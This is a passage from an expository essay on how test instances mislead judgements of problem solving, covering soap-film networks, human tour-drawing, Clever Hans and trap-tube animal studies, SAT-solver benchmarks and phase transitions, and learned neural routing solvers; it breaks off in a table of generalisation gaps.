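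The first premise is the weak point. A film stops moving when any small change would lengthen it, but a different film may still be shorter. Suppose six pins stand at the corners of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1. The shortest network connecting them consists of five of the six sides and has length 5. A film with a junction in the centre and three arms, each forking to two neighbouring pins, has length 5.20. Moving its junctions slightly would make it longer, so it stays in place. *Steiner trees and spanning trees in six-pin soap films* (2008) catalogues several films that form on six pins.

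In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson described testing whether soap films find the shortest network connecting a set of pegs, after someone on a newsgroup bet that no published experiment showed a film missing the optimum. He used glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap, and took instances with three to seven points from a standard online library. With three or four pegs the film usually found the shortest network, but it did worse with more. Dipping the same pegs twice could give different networks, and some films left a peg unconnected. Some contained triangular bubbles, which can't occur in a shortest network, so badly placed pegs are unlikely to explain them. He didn't publish a count of successes, so his test gives no failure rate, but one clear failure is enough to refute the claim that films always find the optimum.

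### People drawing tours

People do far better than slime mould. MacGregor and Ormerod (1996), in *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, asked volunteers to draw tours through 10 and 20 points. The best tours were on average within 0.75% of the shortest. MacGregor and Ormerod proposed that people start from the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around all the points, and then work the interior points into it. They also concluded that a problem's difficulty depends on the number of interior points, not the total number of points.

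The critics replied by objecting to the choice of instances. On a flat map, the shortest tour always visits the boundary points in order around the convex hull. Anyone who follows that order only has to decide where each interior point goes, so following the boundary nearly solves the problem when few points lie inside. Ten points have 181,440 possible tours. If nine of the points are on the boundary, only nine tours keep the boundary order, one for each gap where the interior point could go. With three interior points, 7 × 8 × 9 = 504 tours do.

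Lee and Vickers (2000) argued in *The Importance of the convex hull for human performance on the traveling salesman problem* that the finding about difficulty resulted from how MacGregor and Ormerod had constructed their problems, and that even if true, it would hold only up to about 50 points. Geometry gives some support to this limit. When 10 points are scattered at random in a square, about 6 lie on the hull. With 100 points, only about 12 do, so the hull determines very little of the route on large random maps.

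MacGregor, Chronicle and Ormerod defended the theory with several findings, including that people tend to visit boundary points in order and that their tours rarely cross themselves. MacGregor adds that in the 1996 experiments people's tours turned inwards from the boundary less often than expected by chance. But van Rooij, Stege and Schactman pointed out that a tour that takes the boundary points out of order must cross itself. Someone who merely avoids crossing lines will therefore visit the boundary points in order, even without noticing the hull. In *The roles of the convex hull and the number of potential intersections*, Vickers, Lee and colleagues (2003) proposed another alternative, that people build the tour from local connections between points.

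The critics seem right that the early evidence can't distinguish between these theories. More random maps would not help much, because most sensible strategies produce tours of similar length on them. Researchers need maps where the strategies produce visibly different tours.

Whatever strategy people use, it works on large maps. *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems with Varying Numbers of Nodes* reports that solution times grew linearly or nearly linearly from 10 points to 120. UC Irvine's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem*, the abstract of an October 2025 talk by Sashank Varma, reports that human tours are within 10% of the shortest for up to 120 points. Varma proposes that people group the points into clusters, solve each cluster and join the results. On 52% of trials, a participant's tour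 exactly followed the clusters that participant had marked on the same points. That figure needs a baseline, because short tours tend to cover one cluster before moving to the next, whatever method produced them.

Varma calls this performance surprising because the TSP is NP-hard, but Mömke and Zhou's method also gets that close on flat maps in linear time.

*How Well Can Humans Approximate Optimality in Computationally Hard Problems?* (Yadav, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people find short tours without a useful map. The 24 participants saw ten cities on a screen with a travel time for every pair, but the cities' positions were scrambled and gave no information about the times. Participants had 90 seconds for each problem. When the times came from a real flat map, the length of the shortest tour divided by that of the participant's tour averaged 0.83, which corresponds to a tour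 roughly 21% too long. When the times were random numbers, the ratio was 0.69. People found the shortest tour on about 4% of attempts in both cases. On a third NP-hard problem, finding the shortest path between two cities within a cost limit, the ratio was 0.87.

This tests whether human route-finding skill transfers, and it suggests that much of the skill depends on seeing the layout. But reading 45 numbers under time pressure is also slow and tiring, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of seeing the layout.

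Yadav and colleagues argued instead that the theory predicts human performance, because the ranking of the three results matches how well fast algorithms can approximate each problem in the worst case. But a theory about growth with problem size predicts little about problems with only ten cities, and part of the gap between the flat-map and random problems has a simpler explanation. Tours chosen at random average 0.55 on the flat-map problems and 0.37 on the random ones, so bad choices lower the score more on the random ones. Measured from those baselines, participants closed 61% of the distance to the optimum on the flat-map problems and 51% on the random ones, a smaller gap than the one between their scores of 0.83 and 0.69.

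### Clever Hans and the blinded questioner

Comparative psychologists met this kind of difficulty long before the bee studies. In 1904, crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Hans answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was sincere, took no money, and let other people ask the questions. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans by varying what the questioner knew. In one series, the questioner held up a card with a number on it for Hans to tap out. Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner had seen the number, and 8% of the time when he hadn't.

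Pfungst then found that the horse was responding to the questioners' movements. They leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and their heads came up a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Pfungst could make him tap by leaning forward without asking anything. In the laboratory, Pfungst took the horse's part, tapping while people concentrated on a number, and nearly all of his 25 questioners unknowingly revealed it.

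Asking Clever Hans more sums would not have shown whether he could do arithmetic, because the questioners would have known those answers too. A control test, such as using a questioner who does not know the answer, keeps the problem the same but removes information the animal should not need. A transfer test changes the problem itself.

Bees leave scent on the flowers they visit, which could have caused a similar leak in the bee experiments. In 2010 the researchers washed the flowers with ethanol between bees so that no bee could follow another's trail. They deliberately left each bee's own scent in place between its trips, reasoning that it would encourage the bee to keep visiting the flowers in the order it had discovered them. The bees abandoned that order anyway, which makes the result stronger.

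### The trap tube

The best-known transfer tests in animal psychology are designed to show whether an animal understands why its actions work. Food is placed inside a horizontal transparent tube with a small well, the trap, in the middle of its floor. The animal has to push the food out with a stick. If it pushes from the wrong end, the food falls into the trap.

Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave this task to four capuchin monkeys in 1994, and one of them, Roberta, learned to get the food reliably. They then turned the tube over, so that the trap pointed upwards and could catch nothing. An animal that understood the trap would have no reason to prefer either end, but Roberta kept inserting the stick at the end farther from the food. Visalberghi and Limongelli concluded that she had learned a rule about distance and did not understand the trap.

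A year later Limongelli, Sarah Boysen and Visalberghi tested five chimpanzees, and two learned the task. This time the researchers moved the trap off center, so that the far end was sometimes the wrong one. Both chimpanzees still succeeded, so they could not have been using Roberta's rule, but they could have been using a slightly better one, such as always pushing the food away from the trap. In a later study by Daniel Povinelli's group, a chimpanzee called Megan mastered the ordinary tube and then, like Roberta, kept avoiding the inverted trap.

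These failures are less informative than they look, because an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap. Roberta got her food every time, so she might have kept a habit that worked even if she understood the trap perfectly. If an animal that understood the trap would keep the habit nine times in ten, and an animal that knew only the rule would always keep it, then seeing the habit persist favours the rule-only explanation by only 10 to 9. Francisco Silva and colleagues illustrated this in 2005 by giving the task to human adults, who also tended to avoid the inverted trap.

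Amanda Seed and colleagues removed this weakness in 2006 with a tube that had two traps, only one of which worked, so that a wrong choice always lost the food. Seven of eight rooks learned it. The researchers then rearranged the parts so that no familiar visual cue marked the safe side, and one of the seven passed both versions of this test. In 2009 Alex Taylor and colleagues reported that three of six New Caledonian crows solved a two-trap tube. Those three then solved a task with the same causal structure but a different appearance, in which the bird pulls food across a table with a hole in it, but they failed on a tube that combined a trap with a hole. Taylor's team credited the crows with causal reasoning despite this failure, which is a generous reading of results from three birds.

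An animal can also fail because of something unrelated to the trap. Pushing food away is awkward for an ape. When Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call let ten great apes rake the food towards them instead, three avoided the trap when it worked and, unlike Roberta, ignored it when the tube was upside down. The same three failed the original pushing version. Seed and colleagues later built an apparatus that needed no tool, and all eight of their chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap. Fear of new equipment, lack of attention or a hard-to-see change can also make an animal fail. Researchers who alter questions for language models face the same problem, since a model may fail because of the new wording rather than the reasoning.

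When an animal passes, the next step is to check whether another rule would also have passed, as the experiment with a ring of six flowers did for the bees. If the animal fails, the next step is to check whether it can handle everything else the new task demands, ideally with a version that keeps the new equipment but restores the old shortcut.

### Morgan's canon

When two explanations fit the same behaviour, many psychologists apply a principle that Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. He advised against crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain what it did. His example was his terrier, Tony, who could let himself out of a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched the trick develop from an accident, as Tony pushed his head through the railings in one place after another, but a visitor might have thought that the dog understood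 latches.

Morgan knew that the simplest account of a dog opening a gate is often that the dog thinks as a person would, so he did not defend the rule on grounds of simplicity. He later added that the rule does not exclude higher faculties in an animal when there is independent evidence of them.

The philosopher Elliott Sober has asked why the lower explanation should be more likely to be true. Morgan's canon guards against crediting an animal with too much mental ability but not against crediting it with too little, an error the primatologist Frans de Waal calls "anthropodenial". De Waal argues that when closely related species behave alike, the more economical assumption is that they do so for the same reasons. This argument has some force for chimpanzees but very little for bumblebees, which are only distantly related to humans.

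It is also unclear what "lower" means in Morgan's canon. A bee following the nearest-neighbour rule has to see flowers and remember which ones it has visited. The bee in Reynolds and colleagues' model doesn't need to compare the distances to the remaining flowers, but it must add up the length of a whole trip and compare it with a remembered record. The canon doesn't specify which of these is the lower faculty. Simon Fitzpatrick proposed in 2008 that psychologists should drop the canon and accept whichever explanation the evidence supports, or none if the evidence is inconclusive. That is the better policy, provided that people remember that a first success often doesn't show which explanation is right.

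Cameron Buckner has criticised the related habit of judging animals against an idealised picture of human thought. Human adults also avoid harmless traps, and they rarely find the shortest tour of ten cities once the map is scrambled. Without a human group in a trap-tube study, researchers can't distinguish an animal's limits from the oddities of the task, and it is usually easy to test people on the same apparatus.

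## Satisfiability solvers on generated and industrial formulas

Researchers who study SAT solvers can read the program, run it on 100,000 formulas and count every step, while psychologists have to infer a rook's method from a few dozen choices. Even so, solver researchers have repeatedly been wrong about how good solvers were, usually because they misjudged the formulas used to test them.

### Backtracking search

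Most programs that can prove a formula unsatisfiable descend from a procedure that Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam helped to develop around 1960. The program guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and tries the opposite value if it reaches a contradiction. It works out what follows mostly by unit propagation, which means that when all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, it must make the remaining one true to satisfy the clause.

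Take a formula with five clauses:

- not A or B
- not A or C
- not B or not C
- A or D
- B or not D

Suppose the program starts by setting A to true. The first clause then requires B to be true, and the second requires C to be true. That makes the third clause false, so the program goes back and sets A to false. The first two clauses now hold. The fourth requires D to be true, the fifth then requires B to be true, and the third requires C to be false. Every clause holds, so the formula is satisfiable.

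The program explored two branches. A branch is one line of guesses, followed until it ends in a solution or a contradiction. Adding a sixth clause, "C or not D", makes both branches end in contradictions, which together prove that none of the 16 possible assignments works. Researchers often count branches instead of seconds because the count doesn't depend on the computer's speed.

The order of the guesses matters. If the program had started on the five clauses by setting D to true, unit propagation would have made B true, C false and A false, and the first branch would have ended in the solution.

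### Easy on average, with very long clauses

In 1979 Allen Goldberg proved that a stripped-down backtracking program without unit propagation takes polynomial time on average for random formulas. *A History of Satisfiability* reports that the result attracted a lot of attention and that some people still considered it definitive ten years later.

Goldberg's formulas came from a generator that builds each clause by going through all the variables. It adds each variable with probability *p*, adds its negation with probability *p*, and otherwise leaves the variable out. If *p* is 1/3, every formula with a given number of variables and clauses is equally likely, so 1/3 looks like a neutral choice.

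This method of generating formulas favors easy instances because it produces enormous clauses. With 100 variables and *p* = 1/3, a clause contains about 67 literals (a literal is a variable or its negation), and any one of them can satisfy it. A random assignment violates the clause only if the clause contains none of the 100 literals that the assignment makes true. Each of those literals is missing with probability 2/3, so the chance that all are missing is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 in a billion billion. Even with a million clauses in the formula, a random assignment would fail only about once in 400 billion tries.

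Franco and Marvin Paull pointed out in 1983 that random guessing solves nearly all such formulas, so Goldberg's average is almost no evidence of the merits of backtracking. They then analysed the same program on random clauses of a fixed length. With three or more literals per clause and any fixed ratio of clauses to variables, the program almost always takes exponentially many steps. Its task is somewhat harder than finding one solution, because it has to describe them all. But random guessing certainly fails on these formulas. With 100 variables and 400 three-literal clauses, a guess succeeds about six times in a trillion trillion.

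Making *p* small still produces easy formulas, because most then contain an empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. *Probabilistic Analysis of Algorithms for NP-complete Problems* (Franco, 1984) describes two programs, one that guesses at random and one that only looks for an empty clause. Together they handle nearly every setting of *p*. Franco thought these results had little practical meaning, since neither method should be expected to work on an ordinary formula. Formulas with clauses of fixed length seemed to give more serious tests. The hardest were generated at settings where about half the formulas had solutions, which experiments put at roughly four clauses per variable.

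### Clause density and the phase transition

The number of clauses divided by the number of variables is called the clause density. In random 3-SAT, each clause contains three different variables, each negated with probability one half, and the density largely determines whether a large formula has a solution. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. With *n* variables and density *r*, the average number of solutions is therefore

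2ⁿ · (7/8)^(*rn*).

Once *r* exceeds about 5.19, this average shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so almost every large formula is unsatisfiable.

Experiments put the actual change earlier, at a density near 4.27, with estimates from about 4.25 to 4.3. Just below that density almost all large formulas are satisfiable, and just above it almost none are. This is called the phase transition, a term from physics for changes such as water freezing. Ehud Friedgut proved in 1999 that the change becomes abrupt as formulas grow, but according to *A History of Satisfiability*, proofs locate it only between 3.52 and just over 4.5. The lower figure comes from analysing simple programs that set variables one at a time, never go back, and still almost always find a solution.

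Averages can be misleading here too. At density 4.27 with 100 variables, the expression above gives an average of about 220,000 solutions per formula, although many of the formulas have none. Gomes and Walsh (2006) explain in *Randomness and Structure* that a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions pull the average up.

In 1991 Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, linked such transitions to the difficulty of instances. They ran backtracking programs on random instances of several NP-hard problems, including Hamiltonian circuits, graph colouring and SAT, and found that the instances requiring the most computation were near the point where solutions disappear. Solutions are plentiful when there are few constraints, and wrong guesses soon lead to contradictions when there are many. In between, many assignments almost work, and the program must search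 for a long time before ruling them out.

This explanation has held up better than some of the evidence for it. The researchers averaged 20 instances at each point for Hamiltonian circuits but only about five when estimating how often a graph could be coloured, with some points missing because the runs took too long. They had found no way to create hard SAT formulas except by translating hard colouring problems into SAT. They also conjectured that problems solvable in polynomial time have no phase transition, or have one only at a small fixed size, and they reported none for 2-SAT, which has two literals per clause and can be solved in polynomial time. In 1992, three independent proofs showed that the satisfiability of random 2-SAT formulas does change abruptly, at a density of exactly 1, so an abrupt change does not make a problem hard.

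Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, showed how to generate hard random formulas directly by choosing the right distribution and density, though they agreed that random formulas often seem surprisingly easy. With three literals per clause, their program needed the most computation at about 4.3 clauses per variable. They offered these formulas as a benchmark, and researchers still use them to test solvers and, lately, language models.

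Density also provides a shortcut when a test asks only yes-or-no questions. On large random formulas away from the transition, a system will nearly always be right if it counts clauses and variables and answers "satisfiable" whenever the ratio of clauses to variables is below 4.27. This shortcut doesn't help a solver that must produce an assignment or a proof.

The common phrase "easy-hard-easy" exaggerates how quickly difficulty falls above the transition. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* gives a method that almost always proves a random 3-SAT formula unsatisfiable in 2^(*cn*/*r*) steps, where *n* is the number of variables, *r* is the number of clauses per variable, and *c* is a constant. Doubling *r* therefore only halves the exponent. The bound becomes polynomial at about *n*²/log *n* clauses. Ignoring constant factors, that is over 100,000 clauses for 1,000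 variables, compared with 4,270 at the transition.

Mixtures of two-literal and three-literal clauses are another case where NP-hardness is a poor guide to typical difficulty. Any fixed share of three-literal clauses, however small, makes the problem NP-hard, but Gomes and Walsh report that the typical solving time on random mixtures seems to grow only polynomially when that share is below 40%. Below that threshold, the two-literal clauses alone determine whether a large formula is likely to have a solution.

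### Rare hard formulas in easy regions

Median difficulty can make a generator's formulas look easy even when a few are very hard. Gent and Walsh (1994), in *Easy problems are sometimes hard*, looked for such exceptions with a generator like Goldberg's, adjusted so that clauses had about 3.6 literals on average and never fewer than two. They generated 1,000 formulas with 100 variables at each of 30 densities. The median number of branches never rose above 9, but the worst formula took 9,471 branches, at a density where 99.4% of formulas were satisfiable.

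The pattern recurred in larger formulas, with a better rule for choosing variables, and in random 3-SAT:

| Formulas | Worst case where nearly all are satisfiable | Worst case where the median is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed lengths, 100 variables | 9,471 branches | 623 branches |
| Mixed lengths, 150 variables | 981,018 | 8,982 |
| Mixed lengths, 250 variables, better choice of variable | 907,614 | 576 |
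| Random 3-SAT, 50 variables | 98,996 | 1,238 |

Gent and Walsh also ran the hardest satisfiable 100-variable formula through a simpler version of the program that worked out consequences by unit propagation alone. The run took about a week and 350,163,776 branches, more than the same program needed for a thousand 100-variable formulas from the hard region of random 3-SAT combined.

They then rewrote this formula without changing the problem. They shuffled the clauses and the literals within each clause, renamed the variables, and swapped some variables with their negations throughout. The program found a solution on its first branch for more than half of the rewritten versions.

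The cause was one bad guess. The program always branched on the first literal of the first clause, and in the original version this left a smaller formula with no solution. The program used all but one of its 350 million branches to prove this. A two-branch proof existed, but even the fuller version of the program had trouble finding short proofs. Its median over 500 rewritten versions of the smaller formula was 1,497 branches.

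So most of the difficulty came from the way the formula was written and the program's sensitivity to it. Rewriting the formula is a control test, like Pfungst's use of questioners who did not know the answer. Someone who had tried only the original version would have concluded that the formula was extraordinarily hard, when they would probably have found it trivial after trying one rewritten version.

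In random 3-SAT these accidents are so rare that Gent and Walsh used 100,000 formulas at each density to look for them. A random sample of 1,000 of those formulas would have had a 1% chance of including the hardest one. A user can lose less time to such accidents by restarting the program with different random choices when a run goes on too long, or by running several copies at once. Better rules for choosing variables also help, but they did not eliminate the accidents, as the third row of the table shows.

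### Faults in generators

Some solvers start from a complete assignment and change one variable at a time. They can't prove that a formula has no solution, so testers want formulas known to have one. Using a backtracking solver to pick out the satisfiable formulas limits the test to sizes that solver can handle. The obvious alternative is to choose a secret assignment, then generate random clauses and discard any that the assignment violates.

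Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, report that hiding an assignment in this way makes the formulas relatively easy. One reason is that most literals agree with the secret assignment. Negations can be placed on three variables in eight ways, giving eight possible clauses with 24 literals, 12 of which are true under the secret assignment. The generator rejects the one clause whose literals are all false, which leaves 21 literals, so on average four in every seven are true. A program that sets each variable the way most of its appearances suggest will therefore tend to move towards the solution.

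Achlioptas and colleagues removed this clue by also rejecting clauses that the opposite of the hidden assignment would violate. Six possible clauses then remain for any three variables, and 9 of their 18 literals are true under the hidden assignment, so the count no longer favours either assignment. In tests on four different kinds of solver, the new formulas were much harder than those with a single hidden assignment, and about as hard as ordinary random formulas of the same size and density.

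A generator can also work at small sizes but fail at large ones. Gomes and Walsh discuss four standard generators for constraint problems, which are like SAT except that a variable may take more than two values. If the constraints are tight enough, at least one variable almost certainly has no usable value as the number of variables grows, and a simple check detects this in polynomial time. This flaw was unlikely to occur at the sizes researchers used, but it made it unsafe to extrapolate their results to very large instances.

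The 1991 paper by Cheeseman and colleagues probably contains a plainer error. Besides the constraint problems, they studied the asymmetric TSP, in which the cost of going from X to Y can differ from the cost of going back. They drew random whole-number costs with an average of 10 and varied the standard deviation. Instances with widely varying costs were easy and those with less variation were much harder, and the paper presented the boundary between them as another phase transition.

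Joeri Sleegers and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and concluded that the difference most likely came from rounding. The costs followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of large values and, when the spread is wide, many values close to zero. With a standard deviation of 100, for example, about 37% of the costs are below 0.5 and round to 0. A map of 30 cities then almost certainly has a tour made entirely of zero-cost trips, and the program can stop as soon as it finds one, because no tour can cost less. Rounding made these instances easy by creating zero-cost tours, so the experiment is not good evidence that variation in costs controls the difficulty of the TSP.

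### Why large industrial formulas can be easy

Clause density does not explain why clause-learning solvers cope with industrial formulas that have millions of variables. Hooker (1995) observed in *Testing Heuristics* that practical formulas with the same density vary greatly in difficulty. Researchers have looked for other measurable structure that the solvers might exploit.

One candidate is a small backdoor, which is a set of variables whose values allow a fast procedure such as unit propagation to settle the rest of the formula. In the five-clause example, A alone is a backdoor, because unit propagation settles the rest whichever value A takes. A program given a backdoor of *k* variables would need to try at most 2ᵏ combinations of values, however large the formula was. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman introduced the idea in 2003 and found a backdoor of just 12 variables in a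 planning formula with 6,783. A program could try all 4,096 settings of those 12 in almost no time.

The solver does not know in advance which 12 variables to use, and there are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 from 6,783. The existence of a small backdoor means that a short search exists, but it does not explain how the solver finds it. The planning backdoor was also of a weaker kind, in which at least one setting of its variables leads quickly to a solution. Proving that a formula has no solution requires a set of variables for which every setting leads quickly to a contradiction.

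Treewidth measures how close the connections between variables are to a tree, where two variables are connected if they share a clause. To define it, we put the variables into overlapping groups and link the groups in a tree. Every connected pair must appear together in some group, and the groups containing any given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes this number smallest. For the five-clause formula, the best arrangement uses the groups {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, so the treewidth is 2.

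If the treewidth *w* is small, a program can solve the formula group by group, much as Arora's method combines tables for neighbouring squares, in time that grows with 2ʷ instead of 2ⁿ. Small treewidth therefore guarantees a faster solution, unlike the existence of a hidden backdoor. But industrial formulas often have treewidths far too large for this guarantee to be useful, and clause-learning solvers don't work group by group.

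Community structure is a looser idea. A formula has it if its variables fall into clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. The usual measure, modularity, is the fraction of connections that lie inside clusters minus the fraction expected if connections were random. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* found high modularity in most industrial formulas and little such structure in random ones. Using the clusters to identify useful learned clauses also improved several solvers on industrial formulas. This is better evidence than a correlation because it comes from changing the solver and observing the effect.

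Still, clusters cannot be the whole explanation. Adding a thousand small easy formulas to a hard random one, with no variables shared among them, creates very clear clusters without making the problem easier. Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia proved in 2016 that SAT remains NP-hard on formulas with good community structure. They also proved that for some random formulas with strong clusters, the kind of proof that clause-learning solvers produce must be exponentially long.

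*Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* compared backdoors, treewidth, community structure and other measures on nearly 7,000 industrial and specially constructed formulas. Each measure alone correlated only weakly with solving time, but certain combinations predicted it much better. Until someone finds a better explanation of solver performance, the best evidence that a solver will handle a new industrial formula is that it has handled others from the same source.

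The lack of an explanation also makes industrial formulas hard to imitate. In *Random SAT Instances à la Carte*, Ansótegui and colleagues describe generators meant to produce formulas as close to industrial ones as possible. They set the density so that about half the formulas are satisfiable, which avoids trivial cases, but they also aimed for formulas that are reasonably easy. A solver's success on such formulas is therefore partly due to their being designed that way.

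### Competitions, and small formulas that defeat solvers

The SAT Competition is the best-known public comparison of solvers. In recent years its main track has used about 400 formulas and allowed 5,000 seconds for each. A solver that reports "unsatisfiable" must also supply a proof that a separate program can check. Kissat, written by Armin Biere and colleagues, won the main track in 2024 but, like other recent winners, left a sizeable minority of the formulas unsolved. The competition tries to avoid formulas so easy that they wouldn't separate the entrants, so the unsolved share is not an estimate of how often solvers fail on industrial work.

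In 2025 researchers at Nvidia reported that language-model agents had rewritten solvers from the 2024 competition, using that year's formulas to measure progress. The rewritten solvers then beat the 2025 competition's winners on the 2025 formulas. Testing on the next year's formulas is sensible because a solver tuned too closely to the old ones would probably lose its advantage. The result supports a claim about competition formulas, which change each year but come from a fairly stable community of contributors.

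A formula's size is a poor guide to whether a solver can handle it. A formula stating that 21 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 20 holes has 420 variables and 4,221 clauses, which is tiny by industrial standards. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that formulas of this type need exponentially long proofs in resolution, the form of reasoning behind both backtracking and clause learning. A solver that relies on resolution alone can't finish the 21-pigeon formula in any reasonable time, although a person can see immediately by counting that it can't be satisfied. Some solvers include special rules for counting, which help if the solver detects that the formula is about counting.

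No such trick works for random formulas. *A History of Satisfiability* describes a 1988 proof by Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi that almost all random 3-SAT formulas at a fixed density above about 5.5 need exponentially long resolution proofs. In the early 2000s, a program by Olivier Dubois and Gilles Dequen took about 25 days of processor time to show that one hard random formula with 700 variables had no solution. Computers and solvers are much faster now, but a moderately larger formula would still take as long.

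### Hooker's criticism of benchmarks

Hooker gave a general reason to distrust results on standard benchmarks. A test problem usually first appears in a paper about a new algorithm, and the paper would probably not have been published if the algorithm had done badly on most of its test problems. Benchmark collections therefore fill up with problems that existing algorithms are good at. Researchers then judge later algorithms on the same collections. An algorithm that is good at the problems older ones are bad at will look like a failure, and its inventor may never publish it.

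This can happen without anyone being dishonest. An established algorithm also has the advantage of years of careful programming. Interior point methods are now a standard alternative to the simplex method, but Hooker cites a suggestion that researchers might have thought them too unpromising to pursue if they had appeared a couple of years later, after simplex programs had improved.

Rules introduced by the SAT Competition in 2017 required each team to contribute 20 new formulas, which makes it harder to tune a solver to a fixed collection. At least ten had to be "interesting", and a formula did not count as interesting if the team's own solver could not solve it within an hour. This requirement keeps out formulas that are too hard to help the judges compare solvers, but it also favours formulas that some current solver can already handle.

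Hooker proposed running experiments instead of races between solvers. A race shows which solver is faster but seldom why, because solvers differ in dozens of ways. To find out whether the rule for choosing the next variable matters, researchers should compare programs that differ only in that rule. Hooker and V. Vinay did something similar to test two explanations of why some rules work well. One was that good rules lead to smaller formulas that are more likely to be satisfiable, and the other was that they simplify the formula as much as possible. The experiments contradicted predictions based on the first explanation and agreed with those based on the second. The programs were slower than the best ones available, so the study would have counted as a failure if judged only by speed.

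Hooker recommended a factorial design for choosing the formulas. The researcher lists the factors that might affect performance, chooses a few levels of each, and generates a batch of formulas for every combination. For example, two sizes, three densities, and clusters either present or absent give 12 combinations, which requires 600 formulas at 50 per combination. The researcher can then see whether clusters make formulas easier when size and density stay the same, and whether the effect appears at every density or only near the phase transition.

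Structures that are common in practice may be so rare in random formulas that they never turn up in a sample. Generating them deliberately ensures that the experiment includes them. It also keeps a researcher from concluding wrongly that density is all that matters, which might happen because nearly all random formulas near the critical density are hard.

A factorial design depends on somebody thinking of the right factors, and Hooker admitted that there was no easy way to do this. Gent and Walsh checked features of their week-long formula such as clause lengths and how often each variable occurred, and found nothing to distinguish it from its easy neighbours. An experiment that varied only those features would have missed the cause. They found the cause by changing the order and the names, which few people would have listed as factors.

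Practitioners can object that artificial formulas are irrelevant to their work. An engineer who checks circuits needs a solver that works on circuits, even if it fails on pigeonhole formulas. Achlioptas and colleagues, whose paper is about generating artificial formulas, agree that real problems are arguably the best benchmark, but they caution that good ones are often scarce and that solvers may become tuned to the few applications that supply them. They also thought that success on real formulas was fairly closely correlated with success on hard random ones in competitions. Solvers later specialised in one or the other, which is hard to reconcile with that view.

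The practitioners are right about choosing a solver, and Hooker largely conceded this by accepting benchmarks as tests of finished products. A solver's expected score depends on how well it does on each class of formula and how often each class turns up in the user's work. A factorial experiment can estimate performance on each class, but estimating the frequencies requires a sample of the actual work.

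Public industrial benchmarks may not represent the problems industry needs to solve. As Hooker noted, many real problems are proprietary, so hardly anyone can judge whether a published collection represents them. An engineer who designs circuits is better placed than most researchers, because she can run the leading solvers on her own circuits, including some that nobody used to tune the solvers' settings.

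## Learned routing solvers on standard and real-world benchmarks

Programmers take years to tune SAT solvers to familiar formulas, but a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, can adapt to one source of instances in days. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained networks on the TSP and related delivery problems, hoping to replace rules that took experts decades to design. They usually tested the networks on new maps from the same generator used for training, so a good score supported little beyond a claim about that generator's distribution.

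### How a network learns to draw tours

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms for Solving Vehicle Routing Problems*, sort the solvers by what the network does. Some networks build a tour city by city, and some repeatedly improve a complete tour. Others guide a classical program, either once at the start or throughout its search.

A solver that builds tours works like the nearest-neighbour rule with a learned score in place of distance. The network takes the coordinates of all the cities as input and gives each unvisited city a probability of coming next. The program moves to the most probable city and repeats the process until no cities remain. Joshi, Cappart and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization*, trained such networks in two ways. In supervised learning, the network was given 1.28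 million maps with tours from Concorde, a program that finds provably shortest tours, and training made the next city in each of those tours more probable. In reinforcement learning, the network generated its own tours, and training made the choices behind the shorter ones more probable.

Researchers usually test the network on new maps of the same size as the training maps and report the average gap between its tours and those of Concorde or another classical solver. Both training and test maps come from a simple generator that places every city uniformly at random in a unit square.

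Maps from this generator have a lot in common. The coordinates always lie between 0 and 1. The cities are spread fairly evenly, so the typical distance from a city to its closest neighbour is about the same everywhere on the map, roughly 1/(2√*n*) for *n* cities. The length of the best tour hardly varies for a given number of cities. It averages 16.55 for 500 cities and 23.12 for 1,000, or about 0.74 and 0.73 times √*n*. Optimal tours also move mostly between nearby cities. *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024) reports that more than 94% of the steps in near-optimal tours go to one of a city's five nearest neighbours, and more than 99% to one of the ten nearest.

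Locality also holds on maps with less evenly spread cities, so a solver that relies on it is using a real feature of flat routing problems. The rule that a leg of length 0.02 is usually good is a shortcut, because it stops being true when the number of cities or the scale of the map changes.

### Changing one feature of the maps

Joshi and colleagues tested their networks on maps of 20 sizes, from 10 to 200 cities. A network trained on 20-city maps did badly on large maps, and one trained on 100-city maps did badly on very small ones. Testing only at the training size had hidden both weaknesses. They also included a trivial baseline, furthest insertion, which repeatedly inserts the city farthest from the tour built so far. A network trained directly on 200-city maps for 500 hours had difficulty beating it.

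The same baseline, insertion, can also outperform neural networks on larger maps. *Position* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 10,000 uniformly placed cities. The Attention Model, an influential solver from 2019, produced tours that were 97% too long when it always took the most probable next city. Insertion tours were 12% too long, and computing them for the whole test set took six seconds.

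Manchanda, Michel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Optimization Heuristics*, varied size, clustering and scale one at a time to separate their effects. They trained a copy of the Attention Model on one setting and tested it on 5,000 maps from each of the others.

| Trained on | Gap there | Tested on | Gap there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cities | 0.08% | 100 cities | 22.61% |
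| 40 cities, spread evenly | 1.47% | 40 cities in three clusters | 32.17% |
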